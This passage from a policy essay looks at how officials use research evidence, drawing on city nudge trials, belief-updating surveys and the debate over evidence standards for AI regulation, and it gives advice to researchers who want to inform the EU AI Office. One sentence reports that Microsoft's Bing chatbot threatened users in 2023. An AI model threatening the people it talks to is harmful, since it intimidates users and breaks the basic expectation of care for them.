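The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities used 38% of the messages with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, a gap that could be due to chance in a sample this small. Whether the city already sent the message mattered far more. Staff only had to change the wording of an existing message, but a new one required a new process, which cities usually didn't set up. Even two new messages that improved results by over 20 percentage points went unused.

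The cities did not decide at random which messages were new, so something else could explain part of the gap. But DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap when they compared trials within a single city, and when they looked only at emails, which cost almost nothing to send. Forecasters, including researchers and government workers, had expected a difference of 11 points, but the actual difference was 55.

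The team also asked officials what would help them use successful results. The officials ranked their leaders making it a priority first, and stronger evidence and reminders last. If the cities had used every effective message, they would have improved their target outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but they achieved an improvement of only about 0.9 points.

A safety researcher should therefore look for ways to improve work the AI Office already does, such as sending requests for information, reading companies' safety reports and commissioning tests. The office can then use a finding by editing an existing document. In the Scientific Panel's one known contribution to the response to the 2026 incidents, its members added questions to requests for information, which the office was already using.

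Staff turnover may matter too. Cities used 33% of the new messages when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19% when everyone had left. That difference could also be due to chance, but it takes little effort to ensure more than one official knows about a result.

### How officials read a result

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the two banks' headquarters and by video call. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated the effect of a school programme, saw new results that Vivalt and Coville had varied at random, and then estimated the effect again.

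The government officials started with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Participants gave better-than-expected results about 0.17 more weight than worse-than-expected ones, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the new result and 1 means accepting it completely. When Vivalt and Coville counted only answers between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

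Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how uncertain a result was, though the evidence for this is weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the three main analyses. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both habits would affect someone who read six studies. That person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while a perfectly rational reader would expect 4.1. The person would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

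Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias towards good news among Brazilian officials and did not find it. Their study used different programmes and kinds of participants from Vivalt and Coville's, so it is hard to say which result would hold at a regulator. Technical staff may be biased too, because Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between researchers and officials.

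People responded more sensibly to uncertainty when they saw the number of participants than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval. For the UK's Zero Energy hacking test, "12 successes in 12 runs" may therefore be more informative to an official than "a lower bound of 78%", and a summary can include both.

Officials also care where the evidence comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked 172 government officials and aid staff to choose between pairs of hypothetical school programmes. The government officials would accept an effect on enrolment 6.4 percentage points smaller if the study came from their own country, and 5.4 points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. Both figures are large, since a typical cash-transfer programme raises enrolment by about 5 points. But officials may choose differently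 in real decisions, and the figure for local experts is especially uncertain.

Nakajima (2021) found a similar preference among US state and local education officials, who favoured larger studies and studies from places like their own. They did not prefer experiments to observational studies.

Schools and families differ between countries, so it is reasonable to want local evidence about a school programme. The same version of an AI model has the same weights in Lisbon as in London, so a British test of what it can do should also apply in the EU. Local evidence matters more for safeguards that depend on language, or for harms that depend on who uses the product. Officials may still discount foreign results more than they should. A researcher outside the EU could make this less likely by asking a European laboratory to repeat the test, or by asking a Scientific Panel member to explain why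 the original result applies in the EU.

### Credible, relevant and fair

An older account helps explain why a strong result may not be enough. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, studied how science informs decisions about the environment and development. They argue that research is more likely to lead to action if it has three qualities at once:

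- Credibility: the methods and evidence are sound.
- Salience: the research answers a question that the decision-maker faces.
- Legitimacy: the people affected think that the researchers worked fairly and took their interests into account.

In a companion paper, Cash and colleagues used cases including US water management, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries to explore how groups judge the same research differently, and how trying to improve one quality can damage another. Such case studies can show how a process works or fails, but they cannot measure how much each quality contributes.

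The EU's arrangements involve several such trade-offs. When the AI Office chooses a contractor's experiments, the results are more likely to answer its questions, but a company may suspect that the office designed the tests to find fault. Secret tests are more credible but seem less fair to the company. Wide consultation helped the legitimacy of the Code of Practice, but it takes months, and a question about one model may no longer matter by the end.

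A research team can avoid some of these problems, for example, by publishing its method and inviting companies to criticise it before choosing which model to test. This would give the companies a fair hearing, and the team could still keep the exact test questions private.

### How much evidence AI rules need

Officials also have to decide how much evidence to wait for. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they need.

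Their argument starts with biases in the existing evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms, such as openly hateful statements, are also easier to measure than others, such as subtle stereotypes. And there is no data on disasters that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

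Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and that AI companies have a similar interest. Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. Policymakers reading the article should have been told about those ties, although they do not make its argument wrong.

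Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because reports and tests produce the missing evidence.

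Such rules also change what companies write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may be used against them in court. A developer that follows this advice may keep few records of its concerns. The AI Office's power to demand documents is of little use if the company never wrote them, so companies must first have a duty to record risks.

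Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, and compare which of them seven jurisdictions have. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had nine in full and five in part, more than any of the others. It lacked only a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. The Code of Practice has since strengthened one of the five partial measures, independent risk assessment, for companies that sign it.

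They are less convincing when they call the harm from making too many companies register their models "practically negligible". That may be true for a large developer, but officials have to read what companies send, and the AI Office's safety team is small. Every unnecessary report leaves them less time for important ones. A process rule should therefore specify what the regulator will do with the information.

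The two sides agree more than their 2024 and 2025 articles suggest. Bommasani and many of the same co-authors have since proposed their own measures, including incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They too warn that tobacco companies used scientific uncertainty to prevent regulation. Both groups therefore want governments to collect evidence now, and both accept that some restrictions need a stronger case.

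The two groups still disagree about what should trigger a rule. Bommasani's group wants policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the extra danger from AI compared with existing tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative. They also defend compute thresholds for process rules, at least until governments can evaluate models well, while Bommasani's group warns against relying on them absolutely.

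Bommasani's group suggests that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still decide in advance which evidence would lead to which response. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice make a biological weapon loses nothing by accepting strict safeguards for a model that does. The Code's capability tiers work similarly, but each company sets its own.

Most of the AI Act's duties for model providers are about process, such as documenting a model, testing it and reporting incidents. The power to take a model off the market is substantive. The duty to reduce systemic risks is between the two, because the Act lets the provider choose the method but expects the risk to fall. Companies and the AI Office are likely to disagree most about the evidence needed for that duty.

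### From town halls to the AI Office

The finding about existing routines probably carries over best, because large organisations of all kinds find it easier to change a document than to start a new process. The AI Office only began enforcing the rules for model providers in August 2026, so many of its routines are still new. A question added to its standard request for information this year, whether good or bad, could stay there for a long time.

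The weak effect of evidence in US cities is a poorer guide to how the AI Office will use research. A city that changes a reminder letter on thin evidence is unlikely to be sued. The AI Office may have to defend a fine at the Court of Justice and could lose if its evidence is weak, so it has a much stronger reason to care whether a result is sound. It may still leave strong evidence unused.

The experiments also did not test what happens when someone disputes the research. Brazil's mayors heard one presenter describe research that no company had a reason to attack. When an AI Office official receives a worrying test result, the developer may respond the next day with a rival study and data that nobody outside the company can check. Simply telling officials about a finding is therefore likely to have less effect than it had on the mayors. Sending the developer's probable objections along with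 the result, and an answer to each, would help.

A mayor could also decide to send a letter without consulting many people, whereas a Commission official who reads a study may have to persuade a head of unit, lawyers and sometimes the AI Board. Hjort and colleagues found that when a mayor had attended the session, the town's tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about reminder letters, perhaps because the mayor could pass on the printed brief. A short document that readers can understand without its author's help is even more useful in a larger organisation.

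Findings about AI models can also go out of date faster. The advice about reminder letters was still good when Hjort and colleagues checked, up to two years later, whether mayors had acted on it. In that time, a developer may replace its leading model several times, so a score for one model has to reach the AI Office within weeks. A better way to test models can stay useful for longer, so a researcher with limited time should usually put the method first and use the latest model as an example.

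To learn which research it uses, the AI Office could also keep a log of the findings it receives, the decision each one concerns and what officials did next. DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year contacting city departments because the trial records did not show what had happened to the results. Publishing yearly totals from the log would show researchers which kinds of evidence the office acts on, without revealing anything about a particular company.
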